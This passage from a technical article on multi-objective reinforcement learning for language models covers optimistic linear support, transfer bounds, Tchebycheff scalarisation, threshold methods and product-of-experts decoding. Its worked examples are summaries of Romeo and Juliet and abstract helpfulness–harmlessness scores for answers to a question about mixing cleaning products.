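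5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The estimate in step 4 is optimistic, which gives the method its name. Each finished run has found the best possible score for its preference, and this sets a limit that no undiscovered policy can exceed at that preference. Solving a linear program then gives the highest weighted score that any outcome could have at the corner weight within these limits.

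On the four summaries, training on the two extreme preferences yields C, with scores (9, 2), and A, with scores (2, 9). Both score 5.5 at equal weights. The runs so far rule out any outcome above 9 on either objective, but they don't rule out (9, 9), which would score 9 at equal weights. Training at equal weights could therefore improve the score by at most 3.5. It yields B, which scores 6.5, an improvement of 1.

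B creates two corner weights. It ties with A when the weight on helpfulness is 1/3, and with C when it is 5/8. The possible improvement is 0.67 at 1/3 and 0.75 at 5/8, so the algorithm trains at 5/8 first and then at 1/3. Neither run finds a better policy, so the algorithm stops after five runs. Three of them found the policies, and two confirmed that there were no others.

The largest shortfall always occurs at a corner weight, so only those weights need to be checked. Alegre and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work by Cheng. Between neighbouring corner weights, one policy remains the best available, so its score changes linearly. The best attainable score is a convex function of the weights, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight. The difference between the two scores is therefore largest at an end of the interval.

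A developer who can accept a small loss can stop earlier, once no priority in the queue exceeds a chosen tolerance. No user then loses more than that tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.75 would make the last two runs unnecessary. This guarantee assumes that each run finds the optimum. If every run only comes within a fixed amount of the optimum, the finished set comes within the same amount of a complete one. RLHF runs aren't guaranteed to do either, so for language models the method is a sensible way to choose preferences, but it doesn't provably limit the loss.

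With two objectives, this procedure is closely related to the Chord algorithm, which repeatedly looks for the point of the front farthest from the straight line between two known points. Daskalakis, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2013) report in *How good is the Chord algorithm?* that it exactly recovers a front with N corners in 2N − 1 optimisation runs, which matches the five runs for three summaries. For an arc of a circle, the number of runs grows with the square root of one over the permitted error, as in the quarter-circle table. They also prove that no method can always stay within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of runs, because a method learns about the front only through its runs.

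In practice, a few well-chosen policies can cover a wide range of preferences. Alegre and colleagues tested their version, which also combines stored policies action by action, on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure under a time penalty. With only three trained policies, it recovered every outcome in the convex coverage set. On a simulated robot arm with four target positions, the method solved the problem after training five policies, while competing methods had not matched it after three times as many.

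One rival method trains next on the preference whose best available score is lowest. On Deep Sea Treasure, it stopped finding new policies once it had solved the preference with the lowest attainable score, and it missed better outcomes for other preferences. Users with the lowest score are the worst off, but they may already have the best outcome possible for them.

Mossalam (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used optimistic linear support with deep networks, training a separate network for each weighted problem in the sequence. Each network requires a full training run, which takes modest compute for a small control problem but a large amount for a language model.

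### A bound for new tasks near trained ones

Research on transfer, in which an agent reuses what it learned on earlier tasks in a new one, provides a similar guarantee. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) study tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, so each task corresponds to a weight vector w_i. A policy's successor features are the expected discounted totals of each feature it collects. If the features are the objectives' scores, these totals serve as the reward vector J.

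When a new task arrives, the agent does not have to pick one stored policy and stick to it. At each step it uses the new weights to estimate how good every action would be under every stored policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This rule, generalised policy improvement, produces a policy π that is at least as good as any of the stored ones, apart from errors in the estimates. The theorem bounds how far π falls short of the new task's own optimal policy, π_i*:

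Q_i^{π_i*}(s, a) − Q_i^π(s, a) ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) · ( φ_max · min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε ).

The terms have the following meanings:

- Q_i^π(s, a) is the total discounted reward on task i from taking action a in situation s and then following π;
- γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, by which each step reduces the value of later rewards;
- φ_max is the greatest possible length of the feature vector in one step;
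- min_j ‖w_i − w_j‖ is the distance from the new task to the nearest trained one;
- ε is the largest error in the value estimates, and has nothing to do with the radius in the definition of the coverage gap.

When ε is zero, the theorem's right-hand side comes from replacing ‖J* − J_j‖ in the shortfall bound with 2φ_max / (1 − γ). No policy's vector of discounted totals is longer than φ_max / (1 − γ), so two such vectors differ by at most twice that length.

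The theorem's bound shrinks only in proportion to the distance between the user's preference and the nearest trained direction, because it assumes the largest possible difference between outcomes. On the quarter circle, suppose φ_max is 1 and a whole response counts as a single action, so that γ can be 0. The bound is then 1.53 with two trained directions, compared with a true worst loss of 0.293. It is 0.78 compared with 0.076 for three directions, and 0.39 compared with 0.019 for five. The bound is even looser for long tasks, since the factor in front of the brackets is 40 at γ = 0.95.

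Barreto and colleagues point out that if balls around the trained tasks cover the relevant part of the weight space, there is a guarantee for every task in that part. In terms of the coverage gap, no user loses much if the gap is empty at a small enough radius and each trained policy is near its optimum. In an experiment with a simulated robot arm, agents trained on four target positions and were tested on eight others. Their performance on the untrained targets rose as they learned the trained ones.

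### The cost of more objectives

With weights in steps of 0.1, m objectives have (m + 9)! / (10! · (m − 1)!) possible weight vectors, one for each way to share ten tenths among the objectives.

| Objectives | Weight vectors in steps of 0.1 | Those with every weight positive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 |

At nine GPU hours a run, training on all 92,378 points of a ten-objective grid would take more than 830,000 GPU hours, or about 95 years on a single GPU. The grid would also be poor, because only the point that weights all ten objectives equally gives every objective some weight. No point would match a user who cares about all ten but about some more than others.

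Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, applied this kind of grid to small control problems, with a separate run for each weighting. They used 11 weightings for two objectives and report 64 for three, although the formula gives 66. Even with so few objectives, they found it difficult to choose weights that sampled the whole front.

Coarser grids are common for language models because each training run takes many GPU hours. Zhou and colleagues measured 13.8 GPU hours to train one model with MORLHF for a safety task and 34 for answering long questions. They used six weightings for the first task and four for the second, for totals of about 83 and 136 GPU hours.

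Even when the preferences are chosen well, the number needed grows with the number of objectives. *Optimal Bound on the Combinatorial Complexity of Approximating Polytopes* (2019) covers how to approximate a convex body, smooth or angular, with a flat-faced shape. In d dimensions, keeping the error to at most t takes on the order of (1/t)^((d−1)/2) corners and faces, and no construction does better in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 requires about 10 points with two objectives, 100 with three, 10,000 with five and a billion with ten. These counts already reflect a loss that shrinks with the square of the distance. If the loss shrank only in proportion to the distance, the exponent would be d − 1, and five objectives would need about 100 million points.

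These counts support the claim that more training is expensive, but only if each preference needs its own full run, which some methods avoid. In *ParetoHqD*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model for each preference on a small set of existing responses whose scores best match it. They then fine-tune each model again on new responses. With two objectives, they generate these responses with only three of the models, however many preferences they serve. An extra preference therefore needs two short rounds of supervised training and no reinforcement learning. They report better results than five other methods on two tasks. The developer still has to store a model for each preference.

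A conditioned model needs no separate runs, and the one that Lee and colleagues trained performed no worse without them. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found that, with a fixed amount of experience, a single conditioned network outperformed collections of 200 networks in simulated control tasks with up to nine objectives. This is probably because separate policies have to divide the experience between them, so adding trained preferences leaves less for each one. The number of points on the front still grows with the number of objectives, but a conditioned model doesn't need a separate training run for each point.

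### Small sets that come with guarantees

A finite set of outcomes can also be chosen so that, for every possible outcome, it contains one that is nearly as good on every objective. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources* that a fairly small set of this kind always exists. Their proof divides the space of scores into boxes whose upper and lower limits on each objective differ by a fixed ratio, such as 1.1, and keeps one point of the Pareto front from every box that contains any.

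Suppose every score lies between 1 and 10 and the ratio is 1.1, so each objective has 25 intervals. For each combination of intervals on all objectives but one, keeping the outcome that scores best on the remaining objective is enough. This takes at most 25 outcomes for two objectives, 625 for three and 390,625 for five. This number grows only moderately as the tolerance tightens, but exponentially with the number of objectives.

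Users with any non-negative weights can find an outcome in the set with at least 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of their best attainable score. This guarantee requires positive scores with a meaningful zero, which reward models fitted to comparisons do not have. The proof shows only that the set exists. Building it efficiently requires a procedure that takes a target for each objective and either finds a solution that meets all the targets or establishes that no solution beats them all by the chosen ratio.

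Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a list of weights fixed in advance is enough when the objectives are linear and any mixture of two solutions is itself a solution. If a solution's scores on all k objectives are within a factor of two of each other, whole-number weights from 0 to 4k²/t guarantee a relative error of at most t. For two objectives and a 10 per cent error, the weights go up to 160, and solutions with less balanced scores need larger weights. The list is far longer than the handful of directions needed for the quarter circle, because it has to work for every front of this kind.

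Finding the smallest set is harder than finding a small one. In *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems*, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis (2008) give an efficient method for a broad class of two-objective problems that finds sets at most twice the minimum size. They also prove that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to do it.

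Much smaller sets are possible if the range of preferences is narrower. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a decision-maker who must choose one policy for several groups, each with its own reward, and who combines these rewards with a generalised p-mean. This is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0, and the reward of the worst-off group at p = −∞. Lower values of p put more emphasis on worse-off groups.

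Their algorithm builds a portfolio, a set of policies in which, for every p up to 1, at least one policy achieves at least a fraction α of the best attainable value. It trains the best policy for a very low p, then searches for a higher p up to which that policy still achieves this fraction. It trains the next policy at that higher p and repeats until it reaches 1. The number of policies is at most a constant times ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible reward. The number of groups does not appear in this bound.

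Kim and colleagues used portfolios of at most ten policies in their three experiments. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy guaranteed 71 per cent of the best value at every p tested, two guaranteed 90 per cent and four guaranteed 99.8 per cent. Five policies picked at random reached only 63 per cent. In the experiment on choosing which mothers receive phone calls from a health programme in India, two policies reached 98 per cent. For a simulated taxi with four routes, three policies reached 97 per cent but eight reached only 87 per cent, which Kim and colleagues attributed to randomness in training. All percentages are relative to the best policy their methods could find, and in each experiment they chose from a finite set of policies trained beforehand.

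A small portfolio can still take many optimisations to build. The five policies for disaster relief took 62. A variant that runs its optimisations where the approximation looks weakest used only five and reached 92 per cent.

Kim and colleagues can ignore the number of groups because a single number, p, specifies each preference they consider. All p-means also treat the groups alike, so swapping two groups' rewards leaves the value unchanged. No p-mean can represent a user who gives helpfulness 80 per cent of the weight and brevity 20 per cent, so a portfolio that is nearly optimal for every p comes with no guarantee for that user.

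## Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Some outcomes can't be reached with any set of weights, so training on more preferences doesn't help a user who wants one of them.

### A compromise that always loses

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model can give three answers. A frank answer scores (10, 0) on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a refusal scores (0, 10). A guarded answer, which names the main dangers but leaves out the chemistry, scores (4, 4). None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front.

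With weight w on helpfulness, the weighted sums are 10w for the frank answer, 10(1 − w) for the refusal and 4 for the guarded answer. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so the frank answer or the refusal always scores 5 or more, and the guarded answer never has the highest sum. A point on the front is supported if it has the highest sum under some weights. The guarded answer is unsupported because it lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). Chen and colleagues note that if a two-objective front bends inwards along its whole length, weighted sums find only its two endpoints.

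The drift penalty does not help. With a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one third, the optimal policy for equal weights writes the guarded answer with probability

1 / (1 + 2·exp(1/β)).

At equal weights, the probability of the guarded answer is about 0.155 at β = 1 and 0.29 at β = 5. It approaches one third as β grows, but only because the policy then stays close to the reference model. Any other weights make the guarded answer less likely. If the reference model gives the guarded answer a probability of 0.8, training at equal weights and β = 1 lowers that to 0.6. A developer could therefore train on every preference from (0, 1) to (1, 0), leaving no coverage gap, and never make the guarded answer more likely than it was in the reference model.

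### Tossing a coin between the extremes

The usual reply is that a policy can randomise. A model that gives the frank answer half the time and refuses half the time averages (5, 5), which beats the guarded answer's (4, 4) on both objectives. The guarded answer is therefore Pareto-optimal among single answers but not among average outcomes.

If two policies have average reward vectors J₁ and J₂, a system that uses the first with probability p and the second otherwise has average reward pJ₁ + (1 − p)J₂. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the set is convex. Every Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximizes the weighted sum for some non-negative weights.

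Tasks with many steps need a longer proof, because blending two policies' action probabilities at each step does not blend their total rewards in the same proportion. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the attainable averages are still convex under these conditions:

- there are finitely many situations and actions, and rewards are bounded;
- the outcome is the expected discounted total of each reward over an unlimited number of steps;
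- in each situation, the policy may give the actions any probabilities.

They point out that for over a decade, researchers believed these sets were irregularly shaped and blamed weighted sums for missing parts of the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) describes the set more precisely as a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners.

Convexity guarantees that suitable weights exist, but setting them precisely enough can be very hard. In the example, the coin toss is optimal only when the weights are exactly equal, and then it ties with both extremes. At a weight of 0.501 on helpfulness, the best policy without a penalty is to always be frank. Lu, Herman and Yu found more generally that almost every set of weights leads to a corner of the polytope, while most of the front lies between corners.

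To fix this, they add a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is largest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. Each set of weights then has one best outcome, and that outcome changes continuously with the weights. On four simulated robots, their method outperformed weighted-sum methods without the term, although they tested only weights within 22.5 degrees of equal importance. But on a one-legged hopping robot, the term lowered the final score at the largest of the four strengths they tried.

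In language-model training, the drift penalty has the same effect. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the penalised problem is generally non-convex in the policy, but becomes strongly convex when rewritten in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Sweeping the weights then reaches the entire front, but at an uneven speed. In the cleaning-products example at β = 1, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the average scores from (4.8, 4.8) to (8.3, 1.5), while raising it from 0.7 to 1 only moves them from (9.5, 0.4) to (10.0, 0.0).

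The convexity result can fail if the set of possible policies is restricted. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when the class of policies is non-convex, as it typically is when a fixed set of parameters defines the policy. A small network might be able to represent a frank policy and a refusing one, but not an even mixture of the two. A developer can still get the mixture by storing both models and tossing a coin to choose between them for each request.

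### One answer or an average

A user who wants the guarded answer gets nothing from the coin toss. They ask once and receive either the frank answer or a refusal. Whether the coin toss counts as an improvement depends on how one applies the user's utility function u, which turns a reward vector into a single measure of satisfaction. There are two possibilities:

- the utility of the average scores, u(E[r]);
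- the average of the utilities, E[u(r)].

E stands for the average over the policy's responses. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies the average of the utilities, known as the expected scalarised return.

If u is a weighted sum, the utility of the average scores always equals the average utility. The two can differ when each extra point on an objective adds less utility than the one before, as with u(r) = √r₁ + √r₂. The guarded answer then has a utility of 2 + 2 = 4, and either extreme has a utility of 3.16. The coin toss has average scores of (5, 5), and the utility of those averages is 4.47, higher than the guarded answer's. But every answer it gives has a utility of 3.16, so its average utility is also 3.16.

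The average of the utilities seems the better criterion for someone who reads one answer. The utility of the average scores suits an operator who handles a million requests and is judged on totals. Fronts plotted from a model's average scores can only support claims about the operator's criterion, because a model whose average is (5, 5) may give moderate answers every time or alternate between reckless answers and refusals.

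The absence of the guarded answer matters only to users whose utility functions are not weighted sums of the scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues that linear functions do not always adequately express what users want. If a user's utility could be any function that rises whenever one score rises and none falls, a developer would need the whole Pareto front.

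Maximising the average utility is difficult in tasks with many steps, because the best next action depends on the rewards collected so far. Peng and colleagues derive an approximate method that tracks these rewards. The problem is simpler for a language model when the reward models score only the finished response, because the developer can replace the weighted sum with u(r(x, y)) in the formula for the penalised optimal policy. With the square-root utility and β = 1, this raises the probability of the guarded answer from 0.155 to 0.54.

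### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The best-known alternative to a weighted sum measures how far each score falls short of an ideal and looks only at the worst weighted gap. For a given request, Tchebycheff scalarisation (also spelled Chebyshev) picks the response y that minimises

T_w(y) = max over i of w_i · (z_i − r_i(y)).

The ideal point z lists the best score attainable on each objective separately, here (10, 10). With equal weights, the frank answer has gaps of 0 and 10, so its loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the refusal's loss is also 5. The guarded answer has two gaps of 6, so its loss is 0.5 × 6 = 3, the lowest of the three. The guarded answer still has the lowest loss for any weight on helpfulness between 3/8 and 5/8.

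| Rule, with equal weights | Either extreme | Guarded answer | Coin toss, by its average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (higher is better) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Square-root utility (higher is better) | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 |
| Tchebycheff loss (lower is better) | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The last column shows that Tchebycheff scalarisation also favours the coin toss when applied to average scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends that form for covering all the Pareto-optimal policies. To favour guarded answers, a developer has to apply the formula to each response and then average the results. With −T_w(y) as the reward, the penalised optimal policy at β = 1 produces the guarded answer 79 per cent of the time.

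*MINT* (2026) applies a similar idea to training data for language models. In each training pair, it prefers the response whose lowest score is higher. The lowest scores in the example are 0, 4 and 0, so the guarded answer would win both of its comparisons. The method needs no weights, so users can't choose between different balances of the objectives.

Chen and colleagues state the general guarantee that an outcome is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if some set of weights makes it a Tchebycheff optimum. "Weakly" means that no alternative is better on every objective at once, though one may be better on some objectives and no worse on the rest. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, (4, 4) has a loss of 3.6, and so would a response scoring (4, 3), because only the largest weighted gap counts.

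This is also what makes the method hard to train with. The maximum has a kink where the worst objective changes, and gradient-based training converges slowly on such functions. The number of steps grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

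S_w(y) = μ · log Σ_i exp( w_i · (z_i − r_i(y)) / μ ).

A small μ makes S_w close to T_w. At μ = 1 and equal weights, the loss is 5.01 for either extreme and 3.69 for the guarded answer. A large μ makes the ranking approach that of a weighted sum. At μ = 10, the loss is 9.74 for either extreme and 9.93 for the guarded answer, so minimizing S_w selects an extreme again. The switch happens at a μ of about 6. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the front cannot work out the safe range in advance.

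### Thresholds and directions

Users may find it easier to state minimum standards than weights. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, ask what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is supposed to mean. Their method, MOPO, maximises one primary objective and sets lower limits on the others:

maximise E[ p(y ≻ y′) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[ q(y ≻ y′) ] ≥ b.

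Here y comes from the policy in training and y′ from the policy that generated the comparison data. The number p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that people prefer y to y′ on the primary objective, q lists the same probabilities for the other objectives, and b lists the thresholds. The constant τ plays the role of β.

A toy problem shows why a threshold can select trade-offs that no weighted sum selects. For a request x and an answer y, both numbers between 0 and 1, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). Both are convex in y, so any weighted sum is largest at y = 0 or y = 1. Maximising (x + y)² subject to a minimum on the other reward selects answers in between. In the experiments, policies trained on weighted-sum labels missed large parts of the Pareto front, while the constrained rule came close to it.

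But MOPO applies its thresholds to averages. In the cleaning-products example, suppose the harmlessness score must average at least 3. Being frank 70 per cent of the time and refusing otherwise gives average scores of (7, 3), which meets the threshold and is more helpful than the guarded answer. MOPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of p + λ·q, which is still a weighted sum, with multipliers λ that the algorithm adjusts until the thresholds hold. Users therefore don't have to search for the right weights, but MOPO does not favour compromises within a single answer.

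It uses preference probabilities instead of raw rewards, which changes the geometry. Suppose the alternatives y′ are drawn evenly from the three answers and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The frank answer then scores (0.83, 0.17), the refusal (0.17, 0.83) and the guarded answer (0.49, 0.49), just below the line between the other two. Whether an answer is supported therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, and a different curve from rewards to probabilities could lift the guarded answer above the line.

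No policy can meet thresholds that are set too high. Thresholds that are too low have no effect, so the model is optimized only for the primary objective. Estimates from limited data can also make a policy appear to meet a threshold when it doesn't, so Agnihotri and colleagues apply the thresholds to deliberately pessimistic estimates. In experiments with seven-billion-parameter models, they report that their method earned higher rewards than the methods they compared it with.

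ParetoHqD, the method by Gu and colleagues that fine-tunes on existing responses, turns a preference into a direction in the space of scores. The direction is a ray that starts at the ideal point r_max and passes through a compromise point W:

W = r_min + w ⊙ (r_max − r_min), ray = { r_max + λ(W − r_max), λ ≥ 0 }.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying component by component, and r_min lists the lowest score on each objective. With equal weights and scores from 0 to 10, W is (5, 5), and the ray runs from (10, 10) through the guarded answer. The two extremes are each 7.1 away from the ray. The guarded answer stays nearest to the ray for any weight on helpfulness between about 0.27 and 0.73.

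Gu and colleagues also object to using weighted sums to choose training data. At equal weights, the frank answer and the refusal have the same sum, so a training set for a balanced user could contain both and teach the model contradictory habits. Selecting by distance to a ray avoids this but ignores quality, since a response scoring (2, 2) is as close to the ray as one scoring (4, 4). Gu and colleagues therefore first discard responses far from the front. They compare responses across the whole dataset, so they can discard a good compromise on a hard request because an answer to an easier request dominates it.

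### Mixed results in experiments

Shah and Jeewa compared weighted sums with Tchebycheff scalarisation on two small control problems, and each method did better on one. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure whose front has ten points and bends inwards, the weighted sum found only the two endpoints with eleven weightings, as theory predicts. Tchebycheff scalarisation found three points, far fewer than its guarantee would suggest. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without scalarising, found nine. Yet the two scalarisations had nearly the same hypervolume, at 777.7 and 779.3 out of a possible 801.8.

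In the other problem, Four-Room, an agent collects three kinds of shape, and the true front is unknown. The weighted sum had a hypervolume of 71.4 and found 12 solutions, compared with 49 and 9 for Tchebycheff scalarisation. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the Tchebycheff rule favoured balance at the expense of high rewards. The learning algorithm is probably part of the cause, because it chooses actions one step at a time. A weighted sum of total rewards can be calculated by adding up the weighted rewards from each step, but the Tchebycheff maximum cannot be broken into steps this way, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the Tchebycheff optimum.

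The smooth form has done better with neural networks. In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang and colleagues found that it gave the most reliable hypervolume on strongly non-convex fronts. They did not know the ideal point, so they updated an estimate of it throughout training. In *Pareto-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning via Smooth Tchebysheff Scalarization*, Bhatnagar, Groth and Madani (2026) trained three protein language models on three laboratory datasets, and their method achieved the largest hypervolume in eight of the nine settings. They scalarise the training problem as a whole, not the rewards of each protein. By the argument about coin tosses, this approach improves coverage of average rewards without specially favouring proteins that are moderately good at everything.

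In robotics, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu's *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* states that weighted sums are stable but cannot reach non-convex regions, while a fixed Tchebycheff rule can reach them in theory but often produces noisy gradients and unstable training. Their method adjusts the amount of smoothing during training.

### Evidence from language models

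When a language model never produces part of the front, the cause may be optimization rather than the weighted sum. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, separates two causes in models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. An "optimization gap" arises when the gradients for different preferences conflict and the model's behaviour becomes fragmented. A "geometric gap" arises when the front is non-convex and weighted sums cannot reach part of it. In the paper's experiments, closing only one gap was not enough.

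*One Model, Many Goals* adapts a copy of the model to each preference separately, so that the preferences' gradients do not interfere, and then combines the adapted parameters into a shared model. It also replaces the weighted sum with a smoothed Tchebycheff loss. The resulting model covered the Pareto front more densely and performed better on preferences it had not seen in training. This improvement does not prove that the original front was non-convex, because a smoother loss can also make training easier.

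In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs in online reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the highly non-convex mapping from a language model's parameters to its scores. This claim has the same difficulty, because a non-convex mapping does not imply a non-convex front, as Jiang, Huang and Chen show for the penalised problem.

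Their experiments point to the optimisation gap instead. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and increased the rewards whenever a checkpoint extended the front. With the REINFORCE algorithm and weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 78.9 to 80.5 per cent, answers became slightly shorter, and clarity improved from 0.977 to 0.988. The new front dominated the one from fixed weights. A dominated outcome cannot be the optimum if all the weights are positive, so the fixed-weight runs had not reached their optimum. With equal weights, the new method shortened the answers but reduced accuracy and clarity.

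Few studies have measured the front's shape directly. Gu and colleagues say only that non-convex fronts "may arise". *Panacea* (2024), which trains one model for all preferences, reports convex fronts on problems with up to ten objectives, in line with its theory. This is weak evidence that no unsupported outcomes exist, because well-optimised weighted sums return only supported points, even when other points are attainable. The result also concerns average scores, for which one would expect convex fronts.

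However, weighted sums can miss some undominated individual answers. Suppose a request has a frank answer and a refusal at the two extremes, and a third answer whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between theirs. Neither extreme dominates the third answer, but half the time it lies below the line between them, so no weighted sum selects it. A proper test would sample many responses to each of many requests, score them, and count the undominated responses that lose under every set of weights. It would also need to ask people whether they want those responses, because few users might choose them.

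## Combining separately trained models

A developer who trains one expert model per objective can serve even users whose preferences are 45 degrees from the nearest expert's without any shortfall, because the experts' probabilities determine the best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives.

### The ideal case

Suppose expert i is the optimal policy for objective i alone under the drift penalty:

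π_i(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r_i(x, y) / β ) / Z_i(x).

Raise each expert's probability for a response to the power w_i and multiply the results:

Π_i π_i(y | x)^(w_i) = π_ref(y | x)^(Σ_i w_i) · exp( w·r(x, y) / β ) / Π_i Z_i(x)^(w_i).

The weights sum to 1, so the reference probability has an exponent of 1. The denominator is the same for every response, so rescaling the product to make the probabilities sum to 1 cancels it. The result is exactly π_w, the penalised optimum for w. With M objectives, models trained for M preferences can therefore serve every user without loss, even though most users' preferences are far from all M. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive this rule for the KL penalty in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* and extend it to a family of similar penalties. Such a combination is usually called a product of experts.

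The four summaries of *Romeo and Juliet* illustrate the rule. The table gives each policy's probabilities as percentages, with β = 1 and the same reference model as before.

| Policy | A: two sentences | B: one paragraph | C: act by act | D: rambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert | 0.0 | 1.9 | 97.3 | 0.7 |
| Brevity expert | 76.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Coin toss between the experts | 38.1 | 11.3 | 48.8 | 1.8 |
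| Product with equal weights | 7.9 | 43.0 | 39.5 | 9.6 |

The last row matches the policy trained directly on equal weights. Neither expert produces B often, but B is the most likely response under the product because A and C each have a very low probability under one of the experts.

The rule also works for negative weights and for weights that do not sum to 1. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) gives the general form, in which the reference model's exponent is 1 minus the sum of the weights. For the direction (0.8, −0.6) on helpfulness and verbosity, the exponents are 0.8 for the helpfulness expert, −0.6 for the verbosity expert and 0.8 for the reference model. In principle, M experts and the reference model therefore cover every preference direction, including those outside the trained range. The product still cannot favour outcomes that no weighted sum selects, such as the guarded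 answer about cleaning products.

### What breaks the rule

In practice, experts do not reach the optimum of the rewards they were trained on, but Hamidieh and colleagues point out that any policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference model's. The product of the experts therefore optimises a weighted sum of their implicit rewards rather than the intended ones. If a harmlessness expert has learned to refuse innocent questions, every mixture that includes it will have some of that tendency.

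The size of the loss depends on L, the largest error in any expert's log-probability for a response. The product's log-probabilities are off by at most L before rescaling and 2L after. Since the penalised loss is β times a KL divergence, it is at most 2βL. Shi and colleagues prove a similar bound that also grows with the experts' distance from the reference model. However, L applies to whole responses, so an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 3 over 300 tokens.

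The rule also depends on the drift penalty. Without it, the helpfulness expert would always write C and the brevity expert would always write A, so neither would contain any evidence that B is a better compromise than D. Shi and colleagues prove that, without a suitable penalty, any rule that uses only the experts and the reference model can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum. With a weak penalty, the experts still contain the needed information, but in very small probabilities. At β = 0.25, the best policy for equal weights almost always writes B, yet the helpfulness expert writes it only about twice in a million responses. Training almost never samples such rare responses, so the expert's probabilities for them are probably unreliable.

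The experts also need the same reference model and the same β. If their reference models differ, the product is optimal relative to a blend of those models, which may not be a good starting point. If one expert has β = 0.5 and the other has β = 1, the product with equal exponents is optimal for a user with weights (2/3, 1/3). A developer who knows both values can correct for the difference by making each exponent proportional to w_iβ_i.

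The remaining problem is that language models write one token at a time, while the rule applies to whole responses. Suppose every answer to the cleaning-products question starts with either "Keep" or "Mixing", and both experts use each opening half the time. After "Keep", they give identical advice about storage. After "Mixing", the helpfulness expert names the chemicals 99 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to continue, while the harmlessness expert does the reverse. With equal weights, multiplying the probabilities of whole responses gives "Keep" 83 per cent of the time, because the experts assign the same probabilities to what follows it. Multiplying one token at a time gives "Keep" only half the time, because the experts' probabilities differ only after "Mixing" has been written. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the two procedures agree only in special cases.

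### Mixing next-token predictions

Shi and colleagues accept this approximation in Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD). To write a response, the system repeats three steps for each token:

1. Feed the request and the text so far to every expert.
2. For each possible next token, average the logarithms of the experts' probabilities, using the user's weights.
3. Append the token with the highest average.

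The experts must share a vocabulary but can differ in size. Every token requires a pass through all M experts, and all of them must be in memory. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed. These are small matrices that developers train and add to a base model whose own parameters stay fixed.

In tests with seven-billion-parameter models summarising Reddit posts, MOD generally had a better Pareto front than both parameter averaging and training a separate model for each preference. On an assistant task with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8 per cent higher than that of parameter averaging. It did worse than separately trained models when balancing harmlessness against humour.

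Shi and colleagues also combined three existing models: a coding model with seven billion parameters, and a safety model and a general assistant with 13 billion each. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the mixture solved 45 per cent of coding problems, compared with 42 per cent for the coding model alone, and 44 per cent of mathematics problems, compared with 33. With equal weights, however, it solved only 22 per cent of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The derivation does not cover these models because they do not share a reference model.

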